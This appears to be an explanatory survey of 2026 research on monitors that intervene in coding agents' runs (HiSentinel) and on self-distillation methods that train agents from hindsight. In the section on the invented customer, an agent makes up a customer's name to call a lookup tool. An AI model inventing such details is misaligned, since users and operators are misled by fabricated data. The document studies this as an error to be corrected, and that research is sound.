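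Agents' runs rarely contain a moment when a human has to step in, so Zhao and colleagues needed another source of examples for the "pause" verdict. They used SWE-chat, where agents sometimes call a tool named AskUserQuestion to ask the developer for information, permission or a preference. They cut these runs just before the question, removed the question and its answer from the student's input, and labelled the point "pause". They dropped questions that were optional, premature or already answered in the task.

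These examples train the student but not the teacher. The recorded continuation normally shows what happened when the agent went ahead with its action, but after a question to the developer, it shows what happened once the agent had the answer. Suppose an agent asks which of two databases to migrate, the developer names the second, and the migration succeeds. A teacher given this continuation has both the answer and a record of a successful run, so it is unlikely to recommend a pause. It would undervalue asking, just as the teacher in the coin game undervalued looking under the cup. The student avoids this problem because it learns from the label alone, which marks this as a moment to ask.

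### What the rest of the run reveals

How much a continuation helps a judge depends on how much of it the judge can see. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher* on the household tasks of ALFWorld. They used *decision models*, which answer a question with a choice or a probability instead of text. One of them, JEV, rated how much each of 2,849 actions in 167 runs had helped. It first saw only the prefix and the action, then also the action's immediate result, and then more and more of the remaining run. Adding the immediate result moved an action by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking of its run's actions, and showing the whole run moved it by an average of 3.30 places.

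In one run, the agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. It put the mug away cold, took it out again, heated it in the microwave and put it back. JEV gave these scores:

| Action | Prefix only | With immediate result | With whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Go to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
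| Look around a second time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

The immediate result made the first judgement worse, because a mug in the cabinet looks like progress. JEV gave proper credit to opening the microwave only after it could see the agent heat the mug. The score for the second look hardly changed, since the prefix already showed that the agent was repeating itself. Hindsight mattered most for actions whose value depended on a later step. (A change in ranking doesn't prove that the new ranking is better, though here it plainly is.)

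The choice of question also affects the scores. When Liu and colleagues showed JEV the whole run and asked whether the task would succeed, it scored actions that achieved a subgoal only 0.05 higher than actions that changed nothing, because every action in a run shares the same final result. When they asked whether each action had helped, the difference was 0.36. For SWE-Intervene, GPT-5.5 is instructed to say what one particular intervention would change, which is closer to the second question.

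Liu and colleagues then used JEV's scores as extra rewards to train an agent with 1.5 billion parameters. It completed 82.9% of the household tasks, compared with 72.8% reported in earlier work for an agent that learned from final results alone. JEV completed only 42.9% when it chose the actions itself, so a model can provide useful scores even if it performs poorly as an agent. But scores based on the prefix alone raised the trained agent's success rate to 78–79%, which means that more than half the gain didn't require hindsight.

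Liu and colleagues conclude that decision models are better suited to scoring finished runs than to filtering actions during a run. HiSentinel must filter actions before they are carried out, so its training has to transfer as much as possible of the judgement available in hindsight to a model that sees only the run so far.

### The teacher, the gate and the loss

HiSentinel's teacher is Qwen3-Coder-30B, a coding model with 30 billion parameters, and the students have 0.6 and 1.7 billion. Let x be the student's input (the task, the prefix and the proposed action), f the recorded future including the final result, and y the label. The teacher chooses only between "allow" and "intervene", because natural examples of a necessary pause are scarce. It is trained to minimise −log T(b | x, f), where b is y with "redirect" and "pause" merged into "intervene", and T(b | x, f) is the probability the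 teacher assigns to b. The training settings list the teacher as "frozen", which may only mean that its weights no longer change once the student's training begins.

The student learns all three verdicts from the labels. To compare it with the teacher, the method adds the student's probabilities for "redirect" and "pause" to get a probability for "intervene". For example, a student that gives 70% to "allow", 25% to "redirect" and 5% to "pause" gives 30% to "intervene".

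A gate selects which of the teacher's verdicts the student learns to imitate. The teacher judges each action twice, with and without the future. A verdict passes the gate only if, with the future, the teacher favours the correct verdict and gives it a higher probability than it did without the future. If the correct verdict is "intervene", a rise in its probability from 60% to 90% passes. A drop from 95% to 90% fails, and so does a rise from 20% to 40%, because the teacher still favours "allow".

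With m = 1 when the gate is open and m = 0 otherwise, the student's loss for one example is

L = −log S(y | x) + λ · m · τ² · KL(T_τ ‖ S_τ).

The first term trains the student on the label in the ordinary way. The second moves the student's predictions toward the teacher's and is omitted for the AskUserQuestion examples. The weight λ rises to at most 0.25, so the labels have more influence than the teacher. The subscript τ is a temperature, set to 2, that makes both distributions less extreme. For example, it turns the teacher's 90/10 into 75/25. This softening makes the training steps smaller, and the factor τ² compensates for that.

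Because "correct" means agreeing with GPT-5.5's label, the teacher can never overrule a label. It only adds a degree of confidence, such as 90% for an edit that clearly wrecked the run and 60% for a borderline one. The gate selects cases in which the future was informative, whether or not the student could have predicted the outcome. Some of these cases are accidents that nobody could have foreseen from the prefix, and from them the student can only learn how often similar-looking actions turn out to need an intervention.

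### Learning what to say

A redirect is of little use without a good correction, so Zhao and colleagues also train the student to write feedback. Once it has learned the verdicts, they freeze the part of the model that produces them and train a separate add-on for the feedback. The add-on first learns to imitate 1,345 annotated messages. It then trains on 800 pairs of a better and a worse message, using direct preference optimisation. This method makes the better message more likely relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from the first stage.

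In a test of the finished add-on, 76.8% of the messages were grounded in the evidence and 73.5% gave the agent something it could act on. Without the paired messages, these figures were 69.4% and 65.8%. When verdicts and feedback were trained together, the figures were 66.9% and 63.2%, and the verdicts were also slightly worse.

HiSentinel redirected the agent during a task on Sphinx, a documentation generator. The agent had to suppress a warning about missing documents when an extension had generated them. It proposed adding a branch that did nothing, and the program would still have reached the old warning. HiSentinel blocked the edit and asked for a more focused correction. The agent then reread the code, moved the check before the warning, and passed all the tests. It had failed this task when run without the monitor.

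### Results

Zhao and colleagues first tested the verdicts on 1,243 decision points held out from training. They measured F1, which is high only if a monitor catches most of the necessary interventions and raises few false alarms. The larger student scored 79.0 out of 100 for interventions, while the same model without training scored below 40 with every prompting method they tried.

It did less well on other teams' data. On RootSE, where the task is to find the earliest decisive error in a failed coding run, it named the exact step in 9.8% of runs, compared with 3.9% for the best prompting method on the same model. On R-Judge, a test of safety judgements, its balanced accuracy was 66.1%, where guessing would give 50%. One of the prompting methods did equally well. Much of the high score on SWE-Intervene probably comes from the student learning that dataset's own labelling rules.

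The more important test is whether agents complete more tasks. SWE-bench Verified Mini has 50 tasks taken from real bug reports, which hidden tests grade automatically. Ask or Assume leaves important details out of such reports, so that the agent has to ask for them, and Zhao and colleagues used 100 of its tasks. The larger student produced these results:

| Agent | SWE-bench Verified Mini, alone | With HiSentinel | Ask or Assume, alone | With HiSentinel |
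|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 30% | 44% | 23% | 33% |
| Devstral Small 2 | 20% | 30% | 19% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 66% | 58% | 61% |

With the smaller student, Qwen3-Coder completed 36% and 28%. A simulated user responded to every pause. It had the full task description but could only answer the question it was asked. The competing methods could also question this user but rarely did, so some of HiSentinel's advantage on Ask or Assume may come from asking more often, which is useful but is a different skill from catching a bad edit.

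On SWE-bench Verified Mini, the average number of tokens per task rose from 0.29 to 0.43 million for Qwen3-Coder and from 0.26 to 0.41 million for Sonnet 4.6. These figures almost certainly leave out some of the tokens the monitor reads. HiSentinel rereads the prefix at every step and processes about 382,000 tokens per task with Qwen3-Coder, which would leave fewer than 50,000 for the agent. Each token takes little compute in such a small model, but an operator should still include the monitor's tokens in the total.

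HiSentinel intervened 242 times during the 50 tasks with Qwen3-Coder, nearly five times per task. Zhao and colleagues rated 109 of the interventions as beneficial, 106 as neutral and 27 as harmful. They based these ratings only on what was known before each intervention, because a lucky continuation could make bad advice look good. GPT-5.5 wrote the training labels after reading the continuation, so those labels could have this bias.

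### Is the gain larger than chance?

Qwen3-Coder completed 15 of the 50 tasks alone and 22 with HiSentinel. With the monitor, it completed eight tasks that it had failed alone and failed one that it had completed. If the monitor made no difference, each of these nine tasks would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as eight to one would occur with probability 20/512, or about 0.04. This is moderate evidence that the monitor helps. All ten comparisons, across both students, three agents and two benchmarks, favoured HiSentinel, which strengthens the evidence, although they share tasks and monitors and so aren't independent.

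Agents' scores vary a lot between identical runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on the full 500-task SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst scores of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied even at temperature 0, where a model should always pick its most likely next token, because small numerical differences changed a word early in the run, which then changed what came after.

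The typical standard deviation was 1.5 points. With a tenth as many similar tasks, it should be about √10 times as large, or 4.7 points, and the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 6.7 points. HiSentinel's 14-point gain with Qwen3-Coder is about twice that, but its 6-point gain with Sonnet 4.6 is smaller than one standard deviation and could easily be noise. Princeton's HAL leaderboard for the same 50 tasks, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, lists one agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 that scored 54% in one run and 68% in another, and a second agent that scored 24% both times.

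Zhao and colleagues' own data contain a similar case. To save computation, they let HiSentinel reuse its earlier work instead of rereading the prefix at each step. This should change only rounding, but 13 of 896 verdicts on identical inputs flipped, and Qwen3-Coder completed 18 tasks instead of 22. They kept the slower version, which means they chose the design after seeing its score on the test tasks.

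Scores on SWE-bench Verified, such as 44% or 66%, reveal little about an agent's ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models often failed. Of these, 59.4% had serious flaws, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. All three frontier models OpenAI tested could also reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. The difference a monitor makes is more informative, because the same flaws and memorization affect the agent with and without it. Flawed tests probably make that difference look smaller, since no advice can help an agent pass a test that rejects correct work.

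### Does the gain come from hindsight?

Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The first column gives the F1 score averaged over the three verdicts, and the second gives Qwen3-Coder's results on the 50 tasks:

| Version | Verdicts (F1) | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 81.8 | 22 (44%) |
| Teacher that can't see the future | 77.2 | 18 (36%) |
| No teacher | 76.4 | 17 (34%) |
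| No gate | 78.7 | not tested |

The two weaker versions that ran on real tasks raised fewer false alarms but missed more necessary interventions. Zhao and colleagues argue that misses do more damage, because an agent can often ignore a mistaken warning, whereas a bad action that the monitor allows goes ahead. This is plausible, but the weaker versions lost only four and five tasks, and a change in how HiSentinel reused its computation, which should have been harmless, also lost four.

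More fundamentally, the comparison can't show how much hindsight contributes overall. The version without a teacher and the teacher that can't see the future both learned from GPT-5.5's labels, and GPT-5.5 had read how every run continued. The experiment therefore measures only what a hindsight teacher adds to hindsight labels. To measure the overall contribution, GPT-5.5 would have to relabel the same decision points with the continuations hidden, and a student would have to train on those labels. By the formula Bjarnason and colleagues use, about four runs of each version would be enough to detect a ten-point difference on 50 tasks.

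The labels are also uncertain because each one rests on the single continuation that occurred, and nobody observed what the agent would have done after an intervention. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measure this directly in a simulated back office for an online shop. They restore the exact state before a step, replace one action, and let the same agent continue five times. They then do the same with the agent's original action and subtract its success rate from the replacement's.

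The subtraction makes a large difference. When Canale and Soulis went back to a random step in a failed run and repeated the agent's own action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded, even though they had selected failures that the agent tended to repeat. In such cases, a judge that reads only the failed run could easily attribute the failure to an action that wasn't decisive. A correction can also lower the success rate. In one run, the agent's success rate fell from three in five to zero after a model proposed a different refund amount. The same method could in principle produce labels for a coding monitor, since it needs only an environment that can return to an earlier state and an automatic check of the result. But the extra runs would require much more compute for each label.

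Canale and Soulis also found that a model can be better at explaining a failure than at preventing it. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate on failed runs by 45.2 points when it could read the whole run and choose where to change it, but by 30.6 points when it supervised the same runs live. As a live supervisor, it tended to step in early and make the agent read something, but the agent could still repeat its mistake afterward. The three other models that did both jobs showed no clear gap between them.

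All five live supervisors worked from a prompt alone, and one of the best two was a small open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Zhao and colleagues tested prompting only on the same tiny models that they trained, so it is unclear how HiSentinel would compare with a stronger model given only good instructions.

### Which agents benefit

A monitor can help one agent and harm another. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to predict whether a run would fail. Given one step from a failing run and one from a successful run, it rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. But when its alarms made agents undo their last action or showed them a warning, MiniMax-M2.1's score on a question-answering benchmark fell from 64% to at most 38.5%. Another agent, GLM-4.7, lost between 0 and 4 points.

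Vasudev and colleagues explain this with a simple calculation. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails alone, r the share of those failures that the monitor rescues, and d the share of successes that it spoils. Then

change in success rate = p · r − (1 − p) · d,

and the monitor helps only if p is greater than d/(r + d). With Qwen3-Coder, HiSentinel rescued 8 of 35 failures and spoiled 1 of 15 successes, so r is about 0.23 and d about 0.07. The formula gives the observed gain of 14 points and a break-even failure rate of 23%. For Sonnet 4.6, which failed 40% of the tasks, the same rates predict a gain of 5 points, close to the actual 6.

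The break-even point is very uncertain because it depends on a single spoiled task. With two spoiled tasks, it would be 37%. The rates also differ between agents, and HiSentinel's specific corrections may be less disruptive than a bare warning. Still, the best agents had passed 80% on the full SWE-bench Verified by February 2026, according to OpenAI. If HiSentinel's rates stayed the same, it would slightly lower such an agent's score. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a trial on about 50 tasks before switching a monitor on, and an operator would need to repeat the trial for each new agent.

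## How does an agent learn from a copy of itself that has seen what happened?

HiSentinel leaves the agent itself unchanged. To improve the agent, a trainer has to change how likely it is to write each action, and on-policy self-distillation does this with a teacher that is a copy of the agent. One round of training works like this:

1. The student attempts a task. At each turn it reads the history h and writes an action a, one token at a time.
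2. The trainer collects privileged information c about the turn, such as an error message, the final result, a solution to the task or a comment on the action.
3. The same model reads h and c together and goes through the student's action token by token. At each position it computes a probability for every possible next token. It doesn't write an action of its own.
4. A training step moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's at each position. The step treats the teacher's probabilities as constants, so only the student changes.
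5. The trainer discards the privileged information, and the updated student attempts new tasks.

The loss adds up a divergence D over every turn and every token position k:

L = Σ D( S(· | h, a before k), T(· | h, c, a before k) ).

In the library case, the student writes a command that replaces the old function everywhere. The teacher, a copy of the student that has read about the failed tests, gives the start of that command a lower probability, and the training step lowers it in the student too. The student's probability shifts to whatever the teacher gives a higher probability, which could be the finished fix or a search for the code that calls the function. Which one it is depends largely on what the trainer puts into c, and much of the research on this method is about that choice.

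The student generates the runs because it must later act in situations that its own mistakes have created. A student that trains only on the teacher's runs rarely sees such situations, as *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) points out. *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (2026) compared training on the two kinds of run in a task that uses Wikipedia text. Training on the teacher's runs was faster at first but levelled off at a lower score. Using its own runs also lets the student learn from failures without anyone supplying the correct action for each turn, an advantage that *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (2026) emphasises for long tasks.

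### Forward and reverse divergence

The divergence D can run in either direction. The forward form, KL(T ‖ S), penalises a student mainly for giving too little probability to tokens the teacher considers likely. The reverse form, KL(S ‖ T), penalises it mainly for giving too much probability to tokens the teacher considers unlikely. Suppose an agent must choose between three search queries, and the teacher considers A and B about equally good and C bad:

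| | A | B | C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 50% | 49% | 1% | | |
| Student that commits to A | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.57 | 0.62 |
| Student that spreads out | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.31 | 0.78 |

The student that still chooses both good queries scores better under the forward form, even though it chooses the bad query 30% of the time. The other student, which avoids the bad query but has almost stopped choosing one of the good ones, scores better under the reverse form.

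The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a compromise. It measures how far the teacher and the student each are from the average of the two, then takes the mean of these distances. It is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2, so a single token on which they disagree strongly can't dominate a training step. *SD-Search* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared the three on agents that answer questions with a search engine. The Jensen–Shannon form gave 42.8% correct answers on average, the forward form 41.8% and the reverse form 41.4%. Most changes to what the teacher sees make a larger difference than this.

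The teacher's weights are another design choice. Some methods freeze the teacher at the start of training or of each round. Others let it follow the student slowly, usually by moving its weights a small fraction λ of the way toward the student's after each update:

teacher ← (1 − λ) · teacher + λ · student.

With λ = 0.001, a typical value, one bad update hardly affects the teacher, but over thousands of updates the teacher improves along with the student.

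### One score for the whole run

Most papers on self-distillation for agents use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) as the method to beat. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced in 2024, uses no teacher. The current model attempts the same task several times, and run i, with reward Rᵢ, receives the *advantage*

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

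If two of eight runs succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token in the successful runs and lowers the probability of every token in the failed ones, even those in sensible steps. If all eight runs fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The advantage is also always zero when there is only one run per task.

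Self-distillation gives every token its own target and needs only one run. But following the teacher isn't guaranteed to lead to success, whereas GRPO's signal comes from real outcomes. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) tested this by changing one token in a small model's response to the token that a better-informed copy preferred. At random positions, the change turned a failure into a success in 8.6% of cases and a success into a failure in 8.0%. Changing one token is a very small intervention, so this doesn't show that following the teacher over many tokens is useless. *TISD* (2026) found that a token the teacher prefers can send the student down a useful new path even when it doesn't repair the response. The method therefore lets the student continue from such a token and trains on the new continuation, which improved results in coding and science.

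### From single answers to long runs

Two early methods applied self-distillation to tasks with a single answer. In OPSD, from *Self-Distilled Reasoner* by Siyan Zhao, Zhihui Xie and colleagues (2026), the teacher reads a reference solution to the problem. In SDPO, from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* by Hübotter and colleagues (2026), the teacher reads either a successful solution or feedback on the student's attempt, such as a runtime error or a failed test.

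Researchers had already trained agents with teachers that have privileged information. In LEAP, from *Better than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2024), a teacher that can see the environment's hidden state corrects the student's actions, and the student then fine-tunes on the corrected text. π-Distill, from *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza and colleagues, 2026), trains the teacher and student together with shared weights. It suits cases where a trainer has recorded a stronger commercial model's actions but can't see its reasoning. The recorded actions serve as the teacher's privileged information.

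On long tasks, plain self-distillation can fail badly. *AHEAD* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with 3 billion parameters that answers questions with a search engine was right 31.7% of the time before training and 0.0% after OPSD. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, OPSD raised the model's score from 21.9% to 28.1%, but GRPO reached 75.0%. *What and When to Distill* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent trained with SDPO completed no tasks in WebShop, a simulated shop.

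### A perfect demonstration makes the agent worse

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in what the teacher reads, in *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight*. (They are a different team from the one that used decision models to score ALFWorld runs.) In their main benchmark, τ-bench retail, a customer service agent talks to a simulated customer and uses software tools to look up accounts and change orders. It passes if the database ends up in the right state. They trained agents on 500 of these tasks and tested them on 115 others. They also tested the same agents on airline bookings, which none had trained on, and trained separate agents on WebShop.

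These are the success rates for a model with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3-4B:

| Training | Retail | Airline | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 12.0% | 21.8% |
| Teacher sees a complete successful run | 22.5% | 8.5% | 17.4% |
| Teacher sees only whether the run succeeded | 28.2% | 13.0% | 33.9% |
| Teacher sees only the immediate result of the action | 30.4% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| Teacher also sees a short diagnosis of the turn (HINT) | 34.9% | 19.6% | 68.8% |
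| GRPO, no teacher | 33.2% | 17.8% | 65.0% |

The agent did worse than with no training when its teacher saw a complete solution to the task the agent was attempting, even though this information seemed the most helpful. The same happened with a 30-billion-parameter model, which fell from 33.6% to 26.1% on the retail tasks. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the agent got worse in all six comparisons, across two models and three benchmarks. The loss was the same in all four self-distillation rows, so the harm came from what the teacher read.

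The demonstration is a successful run by another model, whose conversation with the customer differed from the student's. At turn 3, the teacher can see what the other model did at that turn and every later one, so it favours actions that match the demonstration, whether or not they make sense in the student's conversation. Suppose the customer gave her email address early in the demonstration, but the student hasn't asked for it yet. The teacher can favour a lookup with that address, which the student doesn't have. Because the student learns only the average of the teacher's preferences across such cases, it may learn to start lookups without the details they need.

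Liu and colleagues' method, HINT, adds a step before the teacher scores a finished run. The model acts as a *reflector*, which reads the complete run and its result and writes a short diagnosis of each turn, with a corrected action if the right one is clear. It is instructed not to quote later actions or observations. When the teacher scores a turn, it sees the history, the immediate result of the action, whether the run succeeded, and the diagnosis for that turn only. The diagnosis lets the teacher use a conclusion drawn from later events without seeing later actions that it could copy.

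### The invented customer

One turn shows how the diagnosis changes what the student learns. The agent needed to find a customer's account but hadn't asked for the customer's name. It made up a name and called a tool that searches by name and postcode, and the tool found no such user.

A teacher that sees only this reply mostly corrects the name, because the reply suggests that the name was wrong. The student would then learn to write a different name, which it would also have to invent. The actual mistake, according to the diagnosis, was making up an identity. A teacher that sees the diagnosis mostly corrects the choice of tool, which comes before any name appears. The student can learn this correction without knowing who the customer is, because its own context already shows that nobody has given a name.

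This pattern holds for all the turns in which the agent chose the wrong tool. When the teacher saw only the immediate result, 2.2% of the divergence between teacher and student was on the tool's name and 39.8% was on its arguments. When the teacher saw the diagnosis, 37.6% was on the name and 9.1% on the arguments. In both cases, the rest was on the agent's written reasoning.

The diagnosis can also encourage an agent to gather information, which the teacher's labels in the coin game never did. A reflector that has read the whole run can still write that the agent should have asked for the name first, because the comment is about what the agent knew at the time. Some reflectors may not do this, since the instructions only partly enforce it.

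### Learning from diagnoses that are often wrong

One of the researchers checked 75 of the diagnoses by hand. About 59% were correct and 9% partly correct, while 17% were wrong and 15% had no usable content. Some attributed an earlier mistake to the latest turn, some proposed plausible but unsupported actions, and some relied on information that became available only later.

Almost a third of the diagnoses were wrong or empty, but this did surprisingly little damage. The student learns to match the probabilities of a teacher that has read the diagnosis and the corrected action, rather than to write either one itself. The teacher can read a wrong diagnosis or correction and still give the student's sensible action a high probability. Liu and colleagues also tried training the student directly on the corrected actions, which made each wrong correction a target. This reached only 29.1% on the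 retail tasks and 46.7% on WebShop. Converting the diagnoses into one reward per turn did better, at 31.4% and 60.1%, but no longer showed the student which part of an action was wrong.

HINT used 4.87 GPU-hours on the retail tasks and GRPO used 9.60, because HINT ran each task once and GRPO ran each one eight times. Writing and scoring diagnoses adds compute to each HINT run, but not eight times as much. The reduction in compute is better established than the gain in accuracy. On the retail tasks, HINT's lead of 1.7 points corresponds to two of the 115 test tasks, and the averages over three training runs varied by 0.5 points for HINT and 1.1 for GRPO. HINT's lead of 3.8 points on WebShop is more convincing.

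HINT also helps when success is rare. When Liu and colleagues cut the number of turns allowed in training, most runs failed and the agent stopped improving under GRPO, but it continued to learn under HINT. HINT still requires a model that can recognise its own mistakes afterwards. Invented details, malformed tool calls and repeated requests are easy to recognise, but a subtly wrong assumption about a codebase may be harder.

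### Correcting only some of the steps

HINT diagnoses every turn. *HINT-SD* (Yeo, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a separate method despite its name, argues that most turns in a failed run need no correction, because some were fine and others were reasonable reactions to a situation that an earlier mistake had created. The model reads a failed run, picks at most three steps that contributed to the failure, and writes feedback for each. For each chosen step, the teacher reads the preceding history and the feedback, and the student trains only on that step's action tokens, using the reverse KL divergence.

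Yeo and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B on BFCL v3, where an agent calls functions over several turns, and on AppWorld, where it operates simulated apps:

| Method | BFCL v3 | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.9% | 6.0% |
| GRPO | 31.6% | 7.5% |
| SDPO, feedback on the whole failed run | 30.8% | 9.7% |
| OpenClaw-RL, feedback at every turn | 28.3% | 7.7% |
| HINT-SD, first failure-related step only | 36.3% | 16.5% |
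| HINT-SD, up to three steps | 41.9% | 18.5% |

OpenClaw-RL, an earlier method for agents, derives a reward and a text hint for each turn from whatever comes next, such as a user's reply or a tool's output. This works poorly when a mistake's effects show up late, as they often did in the Terminal-Bench failures. HINT-SD uses the whole run to identify which turns were at fault. Its training steps also took less than half as long as OpenClaw-RL's, because it had fewer turns to process.

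The position of the feedback matters as well as its content. Yeo and colleagues took failed runs and gave the untrained model the same feedback either at the start of a new attempt or just before the step it concerned. On BFCL v3, feedback at the start raised the success rate by 2.7 points, and feedback just before the relevant step raised it by 8.7. On AppWorld, the gains were 0.4 and 2.2 points. This test measures whether the teacher acts better with its extra information, which the divergence alone can't show. The teacher's advantage is limited, since even feedback given at the right step rescued only a small share of the failed runs.

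These results don't prove that correcting every turn is a mistake. OpenClaw-RL differs from HINT in both the number of hints and what they are based on. HINT also did well with a diagnosis for every turn. Nobody has compared HINT and HINT-SD on the same benchmark.

*Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps every turn but changes how much weight it gets in training. The method shows the teacher the immediate result of each action and measures how much this changes the probabilities of the tokens the student wrote. A turn's weight is the average size of the change in that turn divided by the average over the whole run. Three equally long turns with changes of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 get weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The average weight is always 1, so giving some turns more weight means giving others less.

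With a 1.7-billion-parameter model on WebShop, the method completed 75.2% of tasks, compared with 56.4% for GRPO. On both WebShop and ALFWorld, it also did better than a version with equal weights, so the weighting contributed to the improvement. Zheng and colleagues note that a large change in probability doesn't prove that the turn caused the final result. For example, an error message after a harmless typo could greatly change the probability the teacher assigns to a turn.

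*ToolOPD* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) bases the weights on the final result instead. Its teacher is a separate, larger model whose parameters stay fixed. The teacher reads the run and its result, then writes one general rule that either describes what worked or warns against the mistake. The method compares the teacher's probability for each of the student's actions with and without the rule. After a success, it trains on actions that the rule makes more likely, and after a failure, on actions that the rule makes less likely. A student with 0.6 billion parameters completed 56.9% of the ALFWorld tasks, compared with 17.5% when it was trained with GRPO. The much larger teacher reached 43.4% with GRPO.

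In the same paper, the researchers left a run unchanged and reversed only the label that told the teacher whether it had succeeded. This substantially changed the credit for 55.2% of the turns in ALFWorld, 25.0% in WebShop and 50.0% in question answering with search. A good deal of the credit that such weights assign therefore depends on the label and not on anything the agent did.

TurnSight, another method, tries to filter out unreliable judgements. It builds several hindsight views of a turn from what the tools returned and keeps the training signal where the views agree. In ToolOPD's tests with a 0.6-billion-parameter student, TurnSight averaged 11.7% on three tool-use benchmarks, slightly below the untrained model's 12.8%. It may do better in the setting it was designed for.

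### Letting the reward set the direction

In most of the methods so far, the teacher determines whether a token becomes more or less likely. *Self-Distilled RLVR*, the paper by Yang and colleagues that found a leftover gap between teacher and student, uses a more cautious design. The reward determines the direction of the change, and the teacher only adjusts its size.

Let Δ be the logarithm of the teacher's probability for a token minus the logarithm of the student's, and let A be the run's GRPO advantage. The method replaces A for that token with

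The formula is A · [ (1 − α) + α · w ], where w is exp(Δ) in a successful run and exp(−Δ) in a failed one, limited to the range 0.8 to 1.2.

Suppose a run has failed, with A = −0.58, and the teacher's probability for a token is half the student's. Then exp(−Δ) is 2, which the limit reduces to 1.2. With α = 0.5, the factor in brackets is 1.1, so the penalty grows from −0.58 to −0.64. For a token that the teacher strongly favours, the penalty shrinks to −0.52. The factor is always positive, so the teacher can never turn a penalty into a reward. α starts at 0.5 and falls to zero over the first 50 training steps, after which training uses GRPO alone.

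SERL, Li and colleagues' method, uses this rule together with a light distillation loss, and applies both only to the words of the action and not to the agent's reasoning. Li and colleagues used it to compare what the teacher should see, with a 7-billion-parameter agent:

| Teacher sees | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (GRPO) | 75.3% | 64.1% |
| Immediate result of the action | 90.0% | 80.1% |
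| The rest of the run | 83.1% | 76.6% |
| A successful run and the immediate result | 90.4% | 81.3% |
| A successful run, the rest of the run and the immediate result | 76.1% | 77.0% |

More information again didn't mean better training. But here, showing the teacher a successful run did no harm when it also saw the immediate result, and may have helped a little. The main danger of a demonstration is that the student will learn to imitate it. In HINT's experiments, the student directly picked up the teacher's preference for copying the demonstration. In SERL, if a run fails, the reweighting can only reduce the penalty on an action that matches the demonstration.

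Li and colleagues also tried concentrating the feedback on meaningful changes of state, by grouping steps in which the environment looked the same or nearly so and merging the feedback for each group. On WebShop, this raised the success rate by 0.6 to 3.4 percentage points in all six set-ups in which the teacher saw a successful run. It lowered the rate slightly in the three set-ups without one. For example, when the teacher saw only the immediate result, the rate fell from 80.1% to 79.3%. This may be because much of a successful run is irrelevant to any one step, so merging removes noise, whereas the immediate result is already specific, so merging loses detail.

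### Hints on errors, and help from luckier attempts

AHEAD, Jin and colleagues' method, uses the same rule but only on failed runs, because the advantage in a successful run already pushes the agent in the right direction. The teacher sees the immediate result of every action. In ALFWorld, a failed action often produces only the message that nothing happened, which indicates an error but not what to do instead. Claude Opus 4.7 therefore reads each failed run, marks the mistakes and writes a hint for each, such as which table to go to first. AHEAD is less self-contained than HINT because it relies on a much stronger model to diagnose the mistakes.

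A 7-billion-parameter agent completed 94.5% of ALFWorld tasks with AHEAD, 87.5% without the hints, and 89.8% with the hints but without the immediate results. Using the teacher on successful runs as well made little difference to that agent but lowered a 1.7-billion-parameter agent's score by 18.8 points. The choice of model to write the hints made little difference to the smallest agent, which scored between 67.2% and 68.0% with four different ones, compared with 46.1% for GRPO. Jin and colleagues suggest that such a small agent can't make use of better hints.

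UniOPSD (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the several attempts that GRPO already makes at each task, with no outside model or written hints. When one attempt fails and another succeeds, the teacher reads the list of actions from the successful attempt and re-scores the failed one. The method then estimates how good each action was in two ways: from the teacher's scores, and by comparing the rewards that followed when different attempts reached the same situation.

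The two estimates differed in sign on about 37% of the ALFWorld steps where both were available, counting steps where one was zero. Since neither is reliable alone, UniOPSD combines them. It gives the teacher's estimates more weight if they have tended to agree with the rewards in the past, then adjusts the balance for each step according to how consistent the evidence is.

The three methods report these results for Qwen2.5-7B, each next to the GRPO score in the same paper:

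| Method | ALFWorld | GRPO | WebShop | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERL | 90.0% | 75.3% | 80.1% | 64.1% |
| AHEAD | 94.5% | 81.2% | 83.6% | 72.6% |
| UniOPSD | 83.6% | 81.2% | 82.0% | 72.6% |

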